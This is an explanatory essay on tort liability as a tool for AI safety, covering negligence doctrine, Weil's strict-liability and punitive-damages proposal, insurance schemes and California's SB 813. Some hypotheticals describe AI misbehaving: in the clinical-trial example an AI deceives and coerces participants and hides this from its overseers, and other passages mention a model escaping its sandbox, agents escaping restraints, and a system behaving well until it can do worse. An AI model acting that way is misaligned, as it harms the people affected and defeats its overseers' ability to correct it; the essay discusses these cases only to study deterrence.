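# Tort liability as a means of enforcing AI safety

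## What negligence law already requires of AI developers

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever is responsible for the injury, usually for money. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as a driver carelessly hitting a cyclist or a factory owner letting chemicals leak into a neighbour's well. The injured person (the plaintiff) brings the suit, has to prove the case, and keeps the award. Most awards consist of compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiff's own loss. A jury can add punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, if the defendant acted outrageously, for instance with reckless indifference to other people's safety.

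Tort law already applies to American AI developers. State judges made most of it, case by case. Its most general rule is negligence, under which anyone who fails to take reasonable care must pay for the harm this causes, if it is a kind of harm the courts recognise. Strict liability, under which even a careful defendant pays, covers narrower categories such as storing explosives in a town. Courts have not settled whether products liability, the set of rules on harm from defective products, applies to AI models, and some members of Congress want to settle the question by statute.

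*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, lists about a dozen suits against AI developers filed by early that year. In one of them, Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal trial court in Florida refused to throw out claims against the maker of a chatbot. Character.AI and Google later agreed to settle that case and four related ones. In another, Raine v. OpenAI, the estate of a teenage boy alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

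The alternative to private suits is public enforcement, in which a regulator or attorney general acts through rules, orders and penalties. For example, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents. The large ones must also publish a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general enforces the act and can do so before anyone is hurt. A regulator tells a company in advance what to do and penalizes it for disobeying, whereas tort law leaves the company to decide how careful to be and a court orders it to pay damages afterwards. A company that expects to pay damages should spend on safety now.

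### When the threat of a bill is enough

How well liability works depends on a few conditions. The standard account of them is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in 1984), which compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

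For AI, two of the four points favour liability and two favour regulation. Developers know far more about their models than any official does, which favours liability. Administrative cost also favours it. Shavell (2012) later argued that a court examines conduct only after harm has occurred, so it has fewer cases and can examine each in more detail. But an AI system could do more damage than its developer could pay for, and a victim may never learn that an AI system was involved, which are both reasons to regulate.

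Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the trade-off into a small piece of mathematics. A company spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society wants the company to choose the x that minimises the total cost,

x + p(x)h.

Now suppose the company has assets y, and victims sue with probability q. It will instead minimise

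x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

If a company has $2 billion in assets, might cause $10 billion of harm and has an even chance of being sued, it will take the level of care appropriate to a harm of $1 billion, a tenth of the real figure. A regulator avoids this dilution of incentives, but it cannot observe each company's potential harm, h. It therefore sets one standard suited to the average, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

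This is why Shavell thinks liability and regulation generally work best together. The regulator can set a minimum standard somewhat lower than it would if acting alone, and the companies that pose larger risks will exceed it because they fear being sued. The exception, which the worst AI catastrophes seem to fit, is when companies' assets or the chance of suit are so low that liability leads no company to exceed the minimum. Regulation alone then does just as well.

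The formula describes strict liability, though, and Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives developers slightly better incentives when an accident could bankrupt them. A developer worth less than $1 trillion might have to choose between two ways of releasing a model, one with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and the other with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt it, so it may as well pick the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release improves its odds of persuading a jury that it was careful and owes nothing. How much this helps depends on whether juries notice the difference in risk.

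In *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, Schwartz (1994) reviewed evidence on whether tort law deters real defendants in fields such as driving, medicine, workplaces and consumer products. He concluded that it deters considerably less than the economic models predict, but still a meaningful amount.

### A stranger misuses a model

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example that shows what negligence covers and where its coverage is uncertain. A company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people might misuse it and without effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Suppose the worm destroys equipment at a hospital, which sues the developer because nobody can find the criminal. The hospital must prove duty, breach, causation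 and damage, each as more likely than not.

**Duty.** Everyone owes a general duty not to create unreasonable risks of physical harm to others, with or without a contract. But courts often find no duty to stop third parties from doing harm, except in situations such as when the defendant had custody of the wrongdoer or actively increased the danger (Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). The hospital will argue that the developer increased the danger by releasing an unguarded model. The developer will compare itself to a gun manufacturer. Some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable, but states have differed sharply.

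**Breach.** The hospital must show that the company took less than reasonable care. If a defendant broke a law designed to prevent this sort of harm, courts treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence (when conclusive, it is called negligence per se). Skipping a precaution that the rest of the industry takes also counts heavily against a defendant. Compliance helps a defendant less than violation hurts it, because a jury can find that the whole industry was careless, and meeting a regulator's rules is ordinarily only evidence of care. SB 53 fits this pattern awkwardly because failing to publish a document rarely causes damage like the hospital's. But the hospital's lawyers can compare the precautions listed in a published framework with what the company did.

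**Causation.** The hospital must show that the criminal would have failed if the developer had used proper safeguards. That claim will be hard to win if he could have got the same worm from another company's model. The hospital may also be unable to show which model he used, especially if the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download, because then no company server would have logged his requests. The hospital must also show proximate cause, which excludes harm that is too remote or unforeseeable. A criminal's intervention breaks the chain of causation if the developer could not have foreseen it. Developers will find that hard to argue, because many of them have publicly warned about this kind of misuse.

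Broken equipment counts as damage, and injuries to patients would too. If the worm had only emptied a bank account or cost a firm its customers, most courts would call that pure economic loss and reject the claim.

The hospital's case is most likely to fail on duty, if the state follows the gun-maker decisions, or on causation, if the hospital can't prove that better safeguards would have stopped the attack. Neither failure is certain. Judges relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan thinks it indefensible to say that developers have no duty to guard against misuse, but he accepts that courts may need to limit the duty,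 because a company that fears every possible misuse will withhold things that are useful to nearly everybody.

### Whose care, and measured against what

In the worm case, the court would judge the people who skipped the misuse tests and those who approved the release. Choi thinks this focus on people is the great merit of negligence. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to technical attributes of a model, such as the computing power used to train it, and products liability depends on a defect in the thing sold. He thinks both let engineers dissociate themselves from the harm they do. He is also unconvinced that a model's unpredictable behaviour excuses its maker, since releasing a volatile system without proper controls is itself the careless act.

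Negligence law usually compares a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, here a reasonable AI developer, who knows the commonly used techniques but need not have adopted the latest research. Choi doubts that this standard will work well yet. Software engineers have argued for decades about what reasonable practice is, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges in its risk framework that the field lacks agreed ways to measure AI risk. He therefore leans towards the customary standard that courts apply to doctors, under which a practitioner who follows an established school of practice has taken due care even if other schools disagree.

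Under a customary standard, courts give up the power to find a whole industry careless, which is a big concession. Frontier AI is an industry of a few companies racing one another, so custom would mean whatever those few do. Choi replies that experts would at least have to say in open court what the custom is, and that developers with obviously unacceptable practices would still lose. This would catch a developer that is unusually reckless, but it would do little about a precaution that every developer has dropped.

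Van der Merwe and colleagues look to regulation for that kind of problem, with tort as a supplement. If forced to choose between regulation and tort, they write, "we should probably choose the former". Their first reason for keeping tort is that the United States had little AI regulation in 2024, and tort could help fill the gap. Their other reasons would hold even under a strong regulator. A court can judge a new technique on its facts without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Many courts in many states are harder to lobby than one agency. Damages make it more expensive to break a safety rule, which is useful if the regulator has trouble detecting violations. And a company that may have to pay damages even after meeting the regulator's minimum has a reason to exceed it.

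They also explain why tort can't do the job alone. Some harms, such as damage to elections, leave no plaintiff with a physical injury or damaged property. Cases can take years or decades. And if every company releases models according to its own estimate of its liability, the company that most underestimates the danger will make the boldest releases. Gabriel Weil, the law professor behind the best-known proposal for strict liability and punitive damages, would still make tort central to enforcing AI safety.

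### Two repairs to negligence

Two years later, Ramakrishnan defended negligence at much greater length and proposed two changes for judges to make to it.

One concerns proof. Suppose a chatbot urges a child to kill himself. Under the ordinary rules, his family has to find out what the company did wrong, which may take years of document requests and an expert witness. Ramakrishnan expects that most such families would eventually find the evidence, but the expense lowers their likely settlement and may stop them from suing at all. Under his *behavioral malfunction doctrine*, the chatbot's conduct would be enough by itself to put the question of breach to a jury. He offers two main tests for a malfunction. The model either did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if done by a human, or violated a clear safety expectation of users or the public. A bolder version would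 make the company prove that it was careful. The doctrine extends an older one called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens through negligence. Ramakrishnan's doctrine would probably help the hospital less, since a model that writes working code on request has not obviously malfunctioned.

The other change would widen the kinds of harm that negligence law covers. The law now mostly ignores purely financial or emotional harm, such as a customer's loss when a carelessly built sales agent defrauds her, or the injury to a minor whom a chatbot draws into sexual conversation. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. He does not want a general duty to avoid causing distress, which might let people sue because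 a company retired a chatbot they loved (some users described something like grief when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025). As precedent, he cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, although the loss was purely financial. Extending that reasoning from employees to software would be a significant step, and judges might well leave it to legislatures.

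### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan argues that liability of any kind can make developers less willing to investigate their own models. A memo that records a danger helps a plaintiff prove causation, and it also shows that the company knew of the danger, which can expose the company to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have had the same reason to avoid investigating their products, but regulators can require them to run tests, whereas society depends on AI companies themselves to discover most of what is known about the risks.

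The argument is sound but omits some of the pressure on developers to test and disclose, of which Ramakrishnan himself gives examples. A developer that skips the tests its rivals run looks negligent. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies on its testing. It told the court that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release and had published the results. Developers have also continued to disclose dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model and publicly gave its hacking abilities as the reason. In June OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices to create known biological threats. Lawsuits also reveal information that companies would rather keep private. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch one day before a Google product.

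This evidence does not remove the worry. The disclosures concern catastrophes that have no plaintiffs yet, and the chilling effect would probably be worst where plaintiffs already exist, as with chatbots and mental health. Outsiders also cannot count the tests that a company decided not to run. Ramakrishnan infers the effect from incentives and from older industries and has not measured it at AI companies, but the inference is strong enough that relying on liability alone would be unwise.

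Ramakrishnan thinks switching to strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence of causation would become even more dangerous for companies to hold. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures require companies to investigate and document risks, and make the resulting record count as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan also raises the possibility of extra damages against a company that failed to discover and disclose a harm, or that never hired independent auditors. He doubts that these measures would be enough, and wants a legal duty to investigate, with independent parties checking the work. This is a change from September 2024, when he argued in the Wall Street Journal that building on tort law was better than premature regulation. By 2026 he thought that dangerous capabilities had begun to arrive.

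### Can courts set the standard?

Negligence law relies on judges and juries to decide what counts as careful AI development. Many people doubt that they can, since they are not engineers and the experts who might educate them often have friends or former colleagues at the companies being sued, or own shares in them. Each state also has its own tort law, so the same release could be negligent in one state but not in another.

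The best reply to the objection that courts lack technical knowledge is that they seldom need to understand the model. Ramakrishnan notes that in a case about a car's design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to sell and the accident record. Juries routinely decide whether people were careless without knowing how brains work. In an AI case, they can ask whether the company ran the usual tests, what the results were, and who decided to release the model anyway. Regulators also know less than the companies they oversee. The shortage of independent experts is a harder problem, which the malfunction doctrine would partly address by letting the most blatant cases reach a jury without an expert.

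Negligence law varies among states, which makes it harder for interest groups to capture, and a developer that sells one model nationwide has some reason to satisfy the strictest court it might face. A statute or an agreed industry standard would give all fifty states a common reference point. Without one, developers have to wait for verdicts to learn what the law requires, but most viable claims settle before judgment. Garcia settled, so other developers learned very little about what a jury would have required of them.

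## Gabriel Weil's proposal for strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, who teaches at Touro University Law Center, thinks AI developers would take too much risk under negligence law even if courts applied it well. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposed holding developers strictly liable for the harm their systems do. They would also pay punitive damages for risking a catastrophe if an accident looked as though it could easily have been one.

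### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

Weil's argument starts from the risk that AI development imposes on people who have no part in the deal between a developer and its customers. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The gamble has an expected payoff of $50 billion for the company. If a life is worth roughly $10 million, the figure US regulators use, the risk of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion, nearly all of it borne by people outside the company.

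Weil argues that negligence law doesn't make developers pay for much of this risk. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making or a smaller car would have sufficed. He expects courts to be just as narrow about AI, asking whether a developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have waited six months. Since nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, a plaintiff will also struggle to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury. Choi and Ramakrishnan are more hopeful about negligence because both think a jury can treat the release itself as the careless act. Strict liability would add less the more often judges allow this.

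Strict liability removes the argument over whether a company took enough care, but it leaves the problem Shavell identified, that a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant who can't cover the award judgment-proof. Weil told AXRP that liability insurance policies topped out at around $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths at the regulators' figure. A catastrophe might also leave no working courts, or nobody to sue. Wrongful-death law in almost every state compensates relatives for what they lose but gives nothing for the dead person's own loss of life, so, read literally, it would award no damages for a quick and painless extinction. Weil doubts any court would go that far, but he wants legislatures to fix the rule.

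Weil would therefore have courts award punitive damages earlier, in smaller cases. His usual example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. Some participants fall ill and sue. Weil thinks the developer got lucky, because a system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do something much worse. Punitive damages in the participants' lawsuit could make the developer pay for that larger risk while it is still solvent and the courts still function.

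### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants courts to treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands like blasting or keeping a tiger. A blaster pays if flying rock hits a passer-by, and a tiger's owner pays if it bites someone, however careful they were. An AI developer would likewise pay for the harm its model causes even if it did everything the industry considers careful, so it would have a reason to ask whether to release the model at all.

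Under the usual American test, an activity is legally "abnormally dangerous" if it creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. A judge decides whether an activity meets the test.

There is a good case that frontier AI meets the first condition. Developers warn that their precautions may fail, and a small chance of an enormous harm can be a significant risk. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that the warnings in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing would help plaintiffs show this risk. He traces the doctrine to Rylands v. Fletcher, an English case of 1868 that made people liable for dangerous things that escape from their control. That rule fits a model that breaks out of its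 sandbox (an isolated computing environment) fairly well.

It is harder to say whether AI is in common usage. Only a few companies train frontier models, but huge numbers of people use them. The official commentary on the American test treats gas mains and power lines as common even where one company runs them, because they are everywhere in the community. A popular chatbot looks more like a gas main than like dynamite. Desai thinks lawyers would have a stronger argument for strict liability with rogue AI that isn't available to most people, which seems right. An escape during internal testing could therefore lead to strict liability even if an ordinary chatbot injury did not.

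Weil considers this extension of the doctrine fairly modest, though he doesn't expect judges to adopt it by default. It would only spare plaintiffs from proving carelessness. The hospital in the worm case would still have to show that the model made a difference and that the harm was of a foreseeable kind. Weil also asks courts to define foreseeable harm broadly, because a misaligned system will rarely fail in exactly the way anyone predicted.

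### The formula

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for what each plaintiff should receive on top of compensation:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm for which no court could practically collect. The jury estimates it as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have done when the developer trained or deployed the system.
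- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve this injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

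The last fraction weights each case by how closely the injury tracks the catastrophe. Suppose the clinical-trial system deceives some patients and gives others the wrong dose because of arithmetic errors. Reducing the deception would probably make a takeover less likely, while correcting the arithmetic wouldn't, so the deceived patients' cases should carry most of the punitive damages. Because the weight is relative to an average, it changes how the damages are divided among cases without reducing the total.

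Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives figures for the trial. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deployment carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic loss is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each gets $20 million in punitive damages.

A $2 billion award makes the developer bear the whole expected loss only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If the chance of that was one in ten, a developer deciding whether to deploy would expect to pay only $200 million, and the award would need to be $20 billion to have the intended effect. The formula gives $20 billion if CT is the harm expected before deployment, but $2 billion if juries take Weil's shortcut and count the compensable harm that the system actually did.

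### Where the money runs out

A hypothetical example, which leaves out the elasticity weight, shows how large the awards can get. A release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, so the expected loss is $1 billion. The firm is worth $100 billion and can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay only $10 million. Punitive damages have to cover the other $990 million.

Suppose the same flaw has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $100 million accident. To raise the firm's expected liability by $990 million, the court must award 100 times that amount when the accident happens. That is $99 billion, which the firm can just about pay. But if the chance of the accident is only 1 in 1,000, the award must be $990 billion. That is almost ten times what the firm is worth, so the firm is judgment-proof in the small case as well as the large one.

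This is one reason Weil wants compulsory liability insurance. A regulator would set the required coverage based on its estimate of the worst harm a system could do. The developer could deploy the system only if an insurer sold it an affordable policy or investors provided enough capital for it to insure itself. Premiums would make the developer pay for risk at release, before any accident. Executives who think AI catastrophe is a fantasy would not worry about punitive damages, but they would still have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover them.

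Insurance on this scale doesn't exist. In his original paper, Weil supposed that losses of up to $1 trillion might be insurable, a hundred times the largest policies he described to AXRP. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among the standard conditions of insurability, and the worst AI harms have no obvious bound. Some states, including California and New York, also forbid insurance against punitive damages, so legislators would have to change those laws too. Until the market grew, a strict insurance requirement would work much like a ban on the most dangerous systems. Weil might accept that, since he says a lab that can't afford insurance for risky virus research probably shouldn't be doing it. But an insurer that lacks capital may also refuse to cover a system that is worth deploying.

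### Would the Constitution allow it?

The US Supreme Court treats grossly excessive punitive damages as a violation of due process. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), it rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be acceptable. The $99 billion award in the invented example has a ratio of 990 to 1.

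Philip Morris v. Williams (2007) may be a worse problem for Weil. The Court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and it said the relevant potential harm is harm the plaintiff might have suffered. Weil's proposal would make defendants pay for a potential catastrophe whose victims would almost all have been people outside the lawsuit.

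He replies that some precedents support high ratios. In TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), for example, the Court upheld a ratio of 526 to 1, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. He also thinks a statute would give companies fair notice of what they might owe, which he sees as much of the Court's concern. That helps with State Farm but less with Philip Morris, where the Court also worried that a defendant can't answer the claims of absent victims.

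State law is also an obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that judges cannot drop this requirement for AI alone. There is no precedent, either, for basing the award on a disaster that never occurred. He therefore looks mainly to legislatures, though he admits that their tort reforms nearly always make it harder to sue.

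Punitive damages also may not deter anyone. In the 1990s the economist W. Kip Viscusi compared states that allowed them with states that didn't, and found no significant difference in accident rates, chemical spills or medical injuries. But those awards were rare and erratic, while Weil's would follow a known formula and wouldn't require proof of recklessness. Viscusi's result is therefore more a warning that the damages may not deter if juries apply the formula badly than a refutation of the formula itself.

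### What if there is no small accident first?

Weil's scheme works only if near misses occur, or at least if developers expect them. As a rule of thumb, he writes in his Noema essay, punitive damages can account for harms 1,000 times the largest insurable one if there are 1,000 warning shots for each uninsurable catastrophe, but only ten times if there are ten. The hypothetical firm's $100 billion can therefore account for a $10 trillion harm if there are 100 accidents per catastrophe, but only a $1 trillion harm if there are ten.

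Nobody knows the real ratio. Douglas, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, an insurance trade article, describes the year's headlines as "awash" with agents escaping their restraints and attacking people and companies. These reports are some evidence that misaligned systems fail in small ways first. They are weaker evidence about a system clever enough to wait, or about a terrorist who needs a model's help only once. Weil acknowledges that his scheme would deter little if developers thought warning shots unlikely. In that case, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

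A related worry is that developers will prevent small accidents and leave the catastrophic risk alone. Under Weil's formula, if a company halves its small accidents without changing N, the punitive damages for each remaining accident double, so the total stays the same. He admits that this fails if the company eliminates small accidents entirely.

In fact it fails sooner, because awards can't exceed what the firm has. When the accident in the hypothetical example has a 1-in-100 chance, the firm's expected payment is about $991 million, including compensation. If the firm cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000, the most it can lose is still $100 billion, so its expected payment falls to $100 million. The firm saves almost $900 million without reducing the risk of the catastrophe. Larger insurance policies would delay this failure, but the elasticity weight wouldn't help, since it only divides the total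 among plaintiffs.

### Juries, surveys and the state as insurer

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could run the scheme. He argues that good correlates of uninsurable risk may be hard to find, and that juries would improvise their estimates, which would vary wildly. This would send developers such a muddled signal that they might consider good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research.

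Weil replies that juries needn't be precise. If their errors aren't biased in one direction, a developer will still expect to pay about the right amount. Regulators have to estimate the same risks, at least implicitly, and before anyone has seen the system fail. This is a good answer to the objection that juries know too little, but the averaging fails when an award would bankrupt the firm. Suppose the right award against the $100 billion firm is $99 billion, and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $198 billion. The average award is right, but the firm can't pay more than it has, so it expects to pay only $50 billion.

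Trout would have the government insure the developers and charge them for it in advance. Anyone using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would pay a fee for each run. Officials would put a value on various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each one is in a regular survey. To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which respondents also predict what others will say and earn more for answers that prove more common than predicted. Part of the revenue would match developers' contributions to safety research.

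The fee has the great advantage of not depending on a small accident happening first. But its quality depends entirely on forecasts, and Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing. The fee would also have to reward precautions. Trout points out that the government charged nuclear plants for indemnity according to their power output, which gave operators no reason to run a given plant more carefully. A fee based only on computing power would have the same flaw. Weil makes much the same objection to AI risk taxes, arguing that they would tax AI in general when they should tax misalignment.

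Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of losses from a nuclear accident, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, considers this precedent a success and says insurers acted partly as regulators. Weil objects that the Act caps liability, which he thinks makes sense for compensating victims but not for making developers careful. He adds that regulators knew how to make reactors safe, whereas no one can yet write equivalent rules for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the familiar objection that state backing can leave the public with the losses and companies with the profits.

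Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published a proposal to make frontier AI companies partly liable for one another's catastrophes, which would give each company a reason to share safety techniques with its rivals. Shared liability would also increase the money available for compensation, though not enough to cover an existential catastrophe.

### Tort at the centre

In Lawfare, Weil responded to van der Merwe and colleagues, who wanted tort to supplement regulation, whereas he wants regulation to supplement tort, largely because developers know more than officials. A rule can require known precautions, but it gives nobody a reason to invent better ones. Negligence has the same weakness, but strict liability doesn't. Weil adds that strict liability would slow innovation only where the risks begin to rival the benefits, and that the government can directly subsidise any benefits to society that AI's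 makers can't capture.

Two recent papers suggest that this last step is less straightforward. The economist Joshua Gans models a provider that sells the same service to attackers, defenders and ordinary productive users (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI*, 2026). In his model, liability can push productive users out of the market, and compensation weakens potential victims' reasons to defend themselves. In some versions, partial liability is best. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it protects if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. Both arguments have more force for everyday harms, which Weil's scheme would also cover, than for extinction, which neither really addresses.

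Weil leaves several problems to other policies, including election disinformation, which he agrees tort law can't reach. If a company publishes a model's weights and this spurs a rival to rush out a dangerous system, the rival's victims can't sue the first company. Companies will underinvest in safety research that benefits everyone, so he would fund it with subsidies and prizes, and a portion of punitive damages could go into an AI safety fund. Developers may need government help against foreign state hackers. Liability does little to deter governments, which are often immune from suit and respond poorly to financial penalties. Weil also accepts safety rules, provided the statute says they don't displace tort claims.

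### The framework in 2026 and a rival bill

Weil's proposal has changed little in outline. In February 2026, he presented it at Harvard as a combination of strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risk (Berkman Klein Center, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2026). In October, he was still calling for changes to make companies liable for catastrophic risks as well as for what their systems do (Weil, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, 2026).

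In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for state legislatures that adopts Weil's strict liability but not his punitive damages. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous by statute, so judges would not have to decide whether it is a matter of common usage. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run (a figure each state could change) and that control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophe. Companies that only deploy, resell or host someone else's model are exempt, as are users and universities. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could recover their full damages from any one of them.

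The bill applies only to catastrophic harm, which means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims and the state's attorney general could sue. A developer couldn't defend itself by showing that it had been careful, or that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. It also couldn't use an arbitration clause to avoid a lawsuit or make its business customers pay the damages. It could still argue that its contribution to the harm was too remote. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the following five years.

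The bill has no insurance requirement and no punitive damages, and its thresholds exclude most of the cases Weil relies on. His clinical trial, with 100 victims, would qualify only if all of them died. The hypothetical $100 million accident would not qualify if it killed few people and did not damage critical infrastructure, and the worm that damaged one hospital probably would not either. The $10 trillion catastrophe would qualify, but the firm could pay only a hundredth of the damages. The bill would do the most good for disasters large enough to meet the thresholds but small enough for a developer to pay for.

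## California's SB 813 and legal protection for certified AI

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026, after its best-known provision had been removed. That provision, a safe harbor, would have protected AI developers from liability if they had a safety certificate from a private inspector. Under the final law, the state will approve independent inspectors of AI systems, but developers don't have to hire one, and a good result doesn't stop anyone from suing them.

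Weil wants developers to expect to pay more for the harm they cause, but the abandoned versions of SB 813 would have let them expect to pay less if they allowed an outsider to check their work.

### The original bargain

The bill began in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep client records. On March 26 its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with a plan for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", private bodies that would certify AI models and applications. The attorney general would approve each body for three years at a time, after judging its staff, its independence from the industry and its plan for checking that developers exercised "heightened care". Certification would be voluntary, and developers who obtained it would have a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The law firm Pillsbury called this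 defence a "certification shield".

Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier itself, sponsored the bill. Supporters held that specialist bodies could update safety standards faster than a government agency, and that developers would voluntarily submit to those standards if doing so reduced their risk of being sued. This reasoning appears in the findings attached to the 2025 drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces.

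Fathom, quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), also cited precedents, including the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes American accounting rules, and LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings. These are good precedents for private standards but poor ones for the legal shield, since investors can sue a company that followed the accounting rules, and LEED certification is no defence if a building's roof collapses. Fathom's third example, cybersecurity frameworks, is closer, though data breaches seldom kill anyone. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow recognised frameworks a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches.

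The policy analyst Dean Ball made a fuller case for private certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, the government would license and oversee private bodies, and developers that opted in would gain protection from tort liability when customers misused their models. The hospital in the worm case would therefore lose its claim against a certified developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. SB 813's first draft protected developers much more broadly, since it covered accidents as well as misuse and made an exception only for intentional misconduct.

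### One death under each version

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, applied the bill's legal protection to an example. A developer obtains a certificate for self-driving software and sells it to a company that runs a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars onto public streets, and one of them kills a pedestrian.

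Under ordinary negligence law, the family could sue both businesses. Their case against the fleet company would be strong, because it knew about the problems. To win against the developer, they would have to show that it had been careless in designing, testing or selling the software.

The March 26, 2025 version made certification an affirmative defense, which defeats an otherwise sound claim once the defendant proves it. Any defendant could use it, so the developer and the fleet company would both win by producing the certificate. The family could overcome the defense only by proving intentional misconduct. Running cars with a known fault is reckless, but the committee considered intent "an extremely high bar" and concluded that the family could hold neither business liable. The certifier might lose its state approval, but that would not help the family. The committee thought the clause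 would also block a suit over a certified chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide, the kind of claim made in Raine.

McNerney agreed to weaken the clause, and the committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0 on April 29. The new text, dated May 1, replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts as true until someone produces contrary evidence. The presumption protected only developers, so the family could now sue the fleet company as under ordinary law. If they sued the developer, the court would presume that it had taken reasonable care until they introduced admissible evidence to the contrary, such as test results in which the software failed to detect pedestrians.

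The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) still called this a shield, but it offered limited protection. The family already had to prove that the developer was careless, so a rebuttable presumption would have changed little once they had evidence of carelessness. It would have mattered more in cases with no direct evidence, like those that Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine is meant to help. It probably would not have affected strict liability claims, whereas the March defence would have defeated those as well as negligence claims.

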